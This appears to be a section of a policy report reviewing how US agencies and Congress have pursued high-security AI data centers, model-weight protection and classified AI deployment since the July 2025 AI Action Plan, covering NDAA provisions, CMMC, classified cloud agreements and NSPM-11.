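RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* also proposes a design for sites that run models without training them, which is closer to what the Action Plan describes. These sites would have few connections, fixed software and tightly restricted entry. Engineers would strip components down to the features they need and use mathematical proofs to check the most critical ones. RAND recommends such sites for national security work and concludes that proven technology is enough to build them today, starting with detailed designs and prototypes.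 In 2024, RAND was much more pessimistic about reaching SL5, but it was then considering entire AI companies, where researchers constantly change the code. Securing a site that runs fixed software is a narrower problem, but an agency would presumably have to wait longer for new models and updates.

It is hard to tell whether the military and intelligence agencies are preparing their own standards, which they might well classify. Breaking Defense reported in 2025 that the Defense Department would lead this work, but NIST has published a draft. The workshop also included a talk on "AI705", an adaptation of the government's rules for secure intelligence rooms, but that proposal came from the SL5 group. One official effort is public. Congress told the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from state attackers (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation,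 and China Decoupling*).

### Requirements from Congress

Unlike the Action Plan, the defense authorization law for fiscal 2026 is binding. It was enacted on 18 December 2025 and gave the Defense Department two tasks that overlap with the plan.

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), Congress gave the department 180 days to adopt a security policy for all its AI. The policy must address attacks such as prompt injection, model tampering and malicious code hidden in model files. Congress also required the department to review its current practices and report the results to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must cover any use of unauthorized AI software and any extra powers or money the department needs. The section doesn't specify what level of attacker the policy must protect against.

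*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Department of Defense to develop a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it acquires. The framework covers model weights, source code, training data and details of the methods behind a system. The department must then change its procurement rules to require contractors that develop, deploy, store or host this AI to follow the framework.

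This requirement covers some of the private developers that the data center passage leaves out. A company that sells a model to the military could have to protect the weights on its own premises, whereas the Action Plan's passage on developers only offers companies help. Developers with no defense contracts would still not be covered.

The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems, the ones likely to interest attackers most. Its strictest tier must offer protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". That is a demanding standard for a commercial contractor, but it isn't the same as SL5, because national security systems vary in how well they are protected.

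Section 1513 also directs the department to draw on NIST's publications as far as feasible, so NIST's voluntary guidance could become part of defense contracts even where NIST has no authority. But the department has to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down, and its leaders strongly favor speed. Kraus quotes the department's AI strategy as saying that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He still thinks Congress and the department broadly agree on cybersecurity.

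### Deadlines and the certification pause

Congress set no deadline for the framework. The department only had to send Congress a status update by 16 June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors. The policy under section 1512 was due at about the same time. In August the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the section 1512 report as still to come. The law doesn't require the department to publish any of these documents, and it is unclear whether the department met the deadlines. Elevate's *AI Framework for CMMC*, an undated guide from a consultancy, describes the framework as still in development after the June deadline had passed. This is fairly weak evidence that the framework is unfinished, though a long wait would not be surprising.

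Section 1513 directs the department to build the framework onto its existing security programs, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC. The department uses CMMC to check whether contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. According to Crowell & Moring, CMMC began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defense law and was not finalized until autumn 2025.

Then, on 13 July 2026, the department halted the next phase of CMMC. Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a compliance company's record of the program, explains that the phase would have expanded the use of outside assessors from November. The department cited a shortage of assessors and the cost, which was about $593,800 for outside certification, compared with $388,600 for a self-assessment. Only about 100 assessors were approved, while the rules affected more than 120,000 small businesses. The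 security requirements remain, but for now the department relies mainly on contractors to assess themselves.

The pause is understandable, since most of these companies make ordinary parts or provide ordinary services. But self-assessment would be a poor way to protect a frontier model from a foreign intelligence service. Secureframe reports that in June the Navy contractor LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had billed the government while failing to meet its security requirements. Government assessors had given it a score of minus 170, on a scale from minus 203 to 110. The department could still insist on government inspections for the few contractors in the framework's top tier, which would need far fewer assessors than CMMC does.

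### The fiscal 2027 bill

Congress's next defense bill could add to these requirements. The Senate's version failed a procedural vote by 50 to 46 on 14 July 2026, and the House passed its own on 22 July. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's version.

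The Senate Armed Services Committee wants the department to deploy AI agents widely and to write security standards for them. The committee would also commission a study of how to make commercial online software available on classified networks. Neither proposal would produce a standard for data centers, but agents with access to classified files would be an obvious target, and a standard for them could fill part of the gap that Guo and Tomlinson identified when they counted agents as insiders.

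*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), offered in the House in June, came much closer to the concerns behind SL5. It proposed that the department prepare strategies to protect the weights of advanced models from well-resourced adversaries, including states, and assess the value of its own highly secure project to develop such models. It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment, and even if it did, the department would only have had to study the project.

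The Senate committee's version also calls for a strategy and roadmap for private data centers on military bases. The fiscal 2026 law already required the department to consider energy and usage requirements when planning data centers on bases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The committee's summary of the new bill doesn't include a security standard for the private data centers.

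## Classified computing and help for AI developers since July 2025

Agencies already had a procedure for approving commercial models on classified networks, so they didn't have to wait for new standards. They have kept using that procedure since the Action Plan came out.

### How a model reaches a classified network

Computers that handle the most sensitive intelligence must be in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a space that officials have accredited under the same secure-room rules that the SL5 draft borrows. Inside a SCIF, a cloud company can run an isolated region, which offers many of its commercial cloud services on separate machines. Amazon's government regions are physically and logically separate from its commercial ones, according to heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*.

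The system also needs an authorization to operate. A senior official reviews its security plan and test results, then signs a document accepting the remaining risk. The required controls come largely from NIST's SP 800-53. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets rules for classified systems, has adopted them with its own changes. The company needs a facility clearance, and the people who run the machines need personal clearances.

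To install an AI model on a classified system, staff scan the weight files for malicious code, check that they match the developer's originals, and carry them in on approved drives or send them through a one-way link. The model then runs without contacting its developer, who can't update it, switch it off or watch for misuse from outside. Staff have to repeat the process for each new version.

Secret approval covers information whose release could seriously damage national security. Top Secret approval covers information whose release could cause exceptionally grave damage, and staff go through a deeper background investigation. The Defense Department also sorts cloud systems by "impact level". Level 6 is for Secret data. Level 7 generally means Top Secret, though Breaking Defense (2026) calls the term semi-official.

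Approval at either level gives a site part of what SL5 requires, such as cleared staff, strong encryption between sites and separation from the internet. But an authorizing official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for a particular mission, while RAND defines SL5 by the attackers a system should stop. Neither approval normally requires two controls central to the SL5 draft: a hardware cap on outgoing data and chips that keep weights encrypted during use. Classified networks also have many users. Jack Teixeira, who leaked Top Secret documents in 2022 and 2023, was a junior member of the Air National Guard with a valid clearance. A model on a Top Secret network is probably much safer than one in a commercial data center, but the approval alone doesn't show that it could withstand an operation by a top state.

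### Cloud capacity and the May 2026 agreements

The largest public commitment came in November 2025, when Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for government customers. It planned to break ground in 2026 and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, about 13 times the threshold for a large project in the July 2025 permitting order. However, that total is spread over three regions, including GovCloud, which handles unclassified work. Amazon didn't announce how much the Secret and Top Secret regions would get. Because $50 billion is a maximum, it could also spend much less.

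Amazon described the investment as direct support for the Action Plan's priorities, though it may well have expanded without the plan. It opened its first Top Secret cloud region in 2014 and its first Secret one in 2017, and demand for AI was already growing. Microsoft, Google and Oracle also sell classified cloud services, and all four companies have held places on the Defense Department's main cloud contract since December 2022.

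In June 2026 Amazon launched a Secret cloud for contractors and offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits, as Konkel (2026) reported in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*. Credits make classified computing cheaper to adopt, which fits the plan's second recommendation, but they also encourage agencies to build their systems around one supplier. A month later CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, partnered with the defense contractor Leidos to run CoreWeave's cloud inside data centers with SCIF accreditation, according to Constantin (2026) in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*. Using accredited buildings should be quicker than building new ones.

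The Defense Department announced on 1 May 2026 that eight companies would deploy their AI on its networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Four are the big cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The others are the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI developers OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* links the deals to its AI Acceleration Strategy and doesn't mention the Action Plan. It doesn't specify the contract values, the amounts of computing or the class of attacker that the systems must withstand. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalizing the details.

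The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* reports that the department had already deployed OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools for military scenarios, and that the agreements extended them to everyday operations. The agreements are therefore good evidence that classified use of AI is growing, but weak evidence that the Action Plan caused the growth. The Office of Sen. Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) raised concerns in July about possible misuse of the tools and how little Congress and the public know about their use.

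Anthropic wasn't among the eight. It had refused to drop contract terms that barred using its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply-chain risk, as Nguyen and Horowitz recount in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Officials fast-tracked moving all the department's classified AI work off Anthropic's models, but the move still took months. In September the department expected to finish by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

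### Classified buildings and leased land

The Energy Department has at least two construction projects for classified computing, neither clearly linked to the Action Plan. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Government Computing Facility*, an undated fact sheet, describes a building of about 329,000 square feet in Tennessee, with two data halls for secure high-performance computing. The other project is an interim classified data center, needed because two existing buildings don't have enough power, cooling or space for expected growth, according to the Department of Energy's *CX-034617* (2025), an environmental notice from that September. The notice modifies an earlier plan, so the project probably predates the Action Plan, and it concerns general computing needs rather than AI.

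The much larger projects on federal land are commercial. The Army and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, have each chosen companies to negotiate leases with.

| Site | Company | Size | First operation planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Bliss, Texas | Carlyle | 1,384 acres | Fiscal 2027 |
| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | CyrusOne | 1,201 acres | Fiscal 2029 |
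| Savannah River Site, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | Not announced |

The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) describes its two sites as commercial projects that the companies will finance, build and run. An Army spokesperson told the news site Truthout that the leases would last 50 years and that the companies could sell spare capacity to other customers. The Army will receive a share of the computing instead of cash rent, according to Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers*.

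The published figures for Fort Bliss are hard to reconcile. Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers* puts the expected cost of each Army project at $2 billion, while a local news report that Truthout cites puts Fort Bliss at three gigawatts. Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts could cost up to $50 billion, so the $2 billion presumably covers only a first phase or excludes the chips.

Building on a military base makes it harder for an intruder to reach a data center, but does little about hackers, suppliers or other customers' staff. The Army could negotiate a separate, more secure hall for its share of the computing, but its March announcement didn't include one. In a May letter, Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, listed "security implications" among local concerns about the project (*Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center*, 2026). Tyson Slocum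 of the advocacy group Public Citizen told Truthout that he feared a "huge public subsidy" to the developers. The Army replied that the companies carry the financial risk and that it gets computing without spending cash.

The Energy Department named Savannah River and three other sites for private AI data centers on 24 July 2025, the day after the Action Plan came out, but it had already listed 16 possible sites in April, according to NNSA (2026). A project at one of the four, Paducah in Kentucky, will involve more than $100 billion, NOTUS reported in *Trump Administration Announces Another Data Center on Federal Land*. The Army and NNSA both connect their projects to the permitting order that President Trump signed alongside the Action Plan. The plan's general push for construction may therefore have helped these projects, but its data center passage doesn't appear to have done so.

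President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program, in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI, using the national laboratories' computers and data. In June 2026 he directed the department to also use it for national security work, in partnership with companies. That could increase demand for classified computing at the laboratories, but the mission is mainly a research program, not a plan to build high-security data centers.

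### Official progress and the June 2026 memorandum

Official accounts give little information about progress on the data center passage. The House Science Committee held a hearing on the Action Plan on 14 January 2026. The only witness was Michael Kratsios, whose office oversees the plan. The committee's background paper for the hearing, *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), lists results for several other recommendations, such as up to $100 million for remotely operated laboratories, but only restates the recommendation on high-security data centers. Committee staff wrote the paper and may not have known about classified work, but they apparently had nothing public to report after almost six months.

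The closest official follow-up is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June. In it, President Trump gave his science adviser and budget director 90 days to draw up a roadmap for computing across the national security agencies, including plans for new AI computing facilities with "the appropriate high security requirements". This goes further than the Action Plan, which recommended standards and wider use but no facilities. The memo doesn't define "appropriate", and the facilities depend on funding from Congress.

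The roadmap was due by 3 September, along with a classified annex, so some of the follow-up may be secret. The memo doesn't require officials to publish the roadmap, and no public version seems to have appeared by December. The Defense Department, through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the director of national intelligence also had until early October to submit methods for testing AI, including ways to verify that high-security systems meet their requirements. Those methods could eventually give inspectors something to test against, which NIST's draft doesn't.

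NIST has no assigned role in the roadmap, and its parent, the Commerce Department, isn't among the agencies the memo addresses. Those writing the roadmap can consult other agencies, but they don't have to involve NIST, which produced the only official draft on AI data center security so far.

The memo also tells agencies to adopt the newest models faster and close the gap with what the public can use. It reflects a growing White House view that security agencies are moving too slowly, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Agencies could meet this demand for faster adoption by putting more models on existing networks, without making those networks any harder to break into.

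### Help for AI developers

NSPM-11 is also the fullest response to the developer passage. It gave the Defense and Energy departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies. They are to work through the NSA's AI Security Center, set up in 2023. Partners could receive threat intelligence, take part in joint exercises in which testers attack their systems, and get help protecting data centers and doing research they can't carry out alone.

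The agencies may also help companies vet their staff, which could matter a great deal given the SL5 Task Force's doubts about private vetting. This help is separate from granting researchers security clearances, which Anthropic had asked the administration to speed up. It is unclear how many partnerships the agencies had formed by the deadline.

Congress had already given the NSA a related job in Section 6601 of the fiscal 2026 defense law, which requires the agency to write guidance on defending American AI from theft and sabotage by states. The NSA must identify weak points in the AI supply chain and ways to detect, respond to and recover from attacks, then share its advice with agencies, researchers and companies in classified and unclassified versions, as WilmerHale explains in *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*. Companies don't have to follow the guidance. A House bill had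 proposed similar guidance, called the "AI Security Playbook", in June 2025, a month before the Action Plan. Section 6603 of the same defense law is more relevant to the plan's other recommendation because it calls for policies on testing publicly available models that intelligence agencies host in classified environments.

CAISI's work with companies is voluntary as well. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI says in its announcement, reprinted in OrangeSlices' *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that it renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the Action Plan and the commerce secretary's instructions. The agreements mostly concern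 CAISI's pre-release tests of what models can do. They also cover research on AI security, but a company could have its models tested under an agreement without storing the weights securely.

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to create a secret test of AI models' hacking abilities and lets the NSA director designate the strongest models as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order also sets up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate to find software flaws and distribute fixes. It expressly rules out mandatory licensing. According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), President Trump had postponed a broader version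 in May, reportedly after technology executives objected.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this approach leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. The order also relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, hadn't specifically requested fiscal 2027 money for it. Early access also creates a security problem, because sensitive details about many companies' models could end up in federal systems and make those systems more attractive to attackers. The order requires agencies to protect what they receive, including from insiders, but leaves the level of protection to later negotiation.

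The administration prefers voluntary partnerships because, it argues, mandatory rules would slow American companies down, and some developers clearly want help. But a voluntary program is weakest with companies that don't want it, and a foreign intelligence service can choose to attack those companies. The government can be much firmer, as when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. It hasn't put comparable pressure on developers in general to protect their model weights, although section 1513 should eventually bind those that sell AI to the military.

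### Dependence on a few suppliers

Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief responsible AI officer, argues that the national security agencies rely on AI infrastructure they don't own and can't replicate. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) adds that interruptions at the data centers behind these systems could endanger vital national functions. Stronger secrecy wouldn't prevent such interruptions.

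The administration is responding by using several suppliers. The Defense Department intends to build its systems so that no vendor can lock it in, and NSPM-11 requires faster purchasing from multiple vendors. The memo also calls for contract terms or other measures to ensure that no company can disable or secretly alter a system that troops depend on. These steps should make it easier to replace one model with another. Replacing the cloud that a model runs on is harder, and most of the eight companies in the May agreements either run large clouds or depend on another company's. Several also depend on Nvidia's chips.

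The memo also narrows agencies' choice of companies by requiring them to end contracts with those that repeatedly act against its policies, as far as the law allows, with exceptions of up to a year. Michael Horowitz, a former Defense Department official, questions how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading developer such as Anthropic. The ban on remote shutdowns only partly addresses the dispute, because a vendor already has no outside connection to a model on an isolated network. As Nguyen observes, the dispute also concerned what the government may lawfully do with a model, and the memo doesn't settle who decides that.

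Using more suppliers also increases the security risk. Each supplier brings its own model weights, staff and updates into the classified region, so a foreign intelligence service has another company to attack before that company's software gets there.
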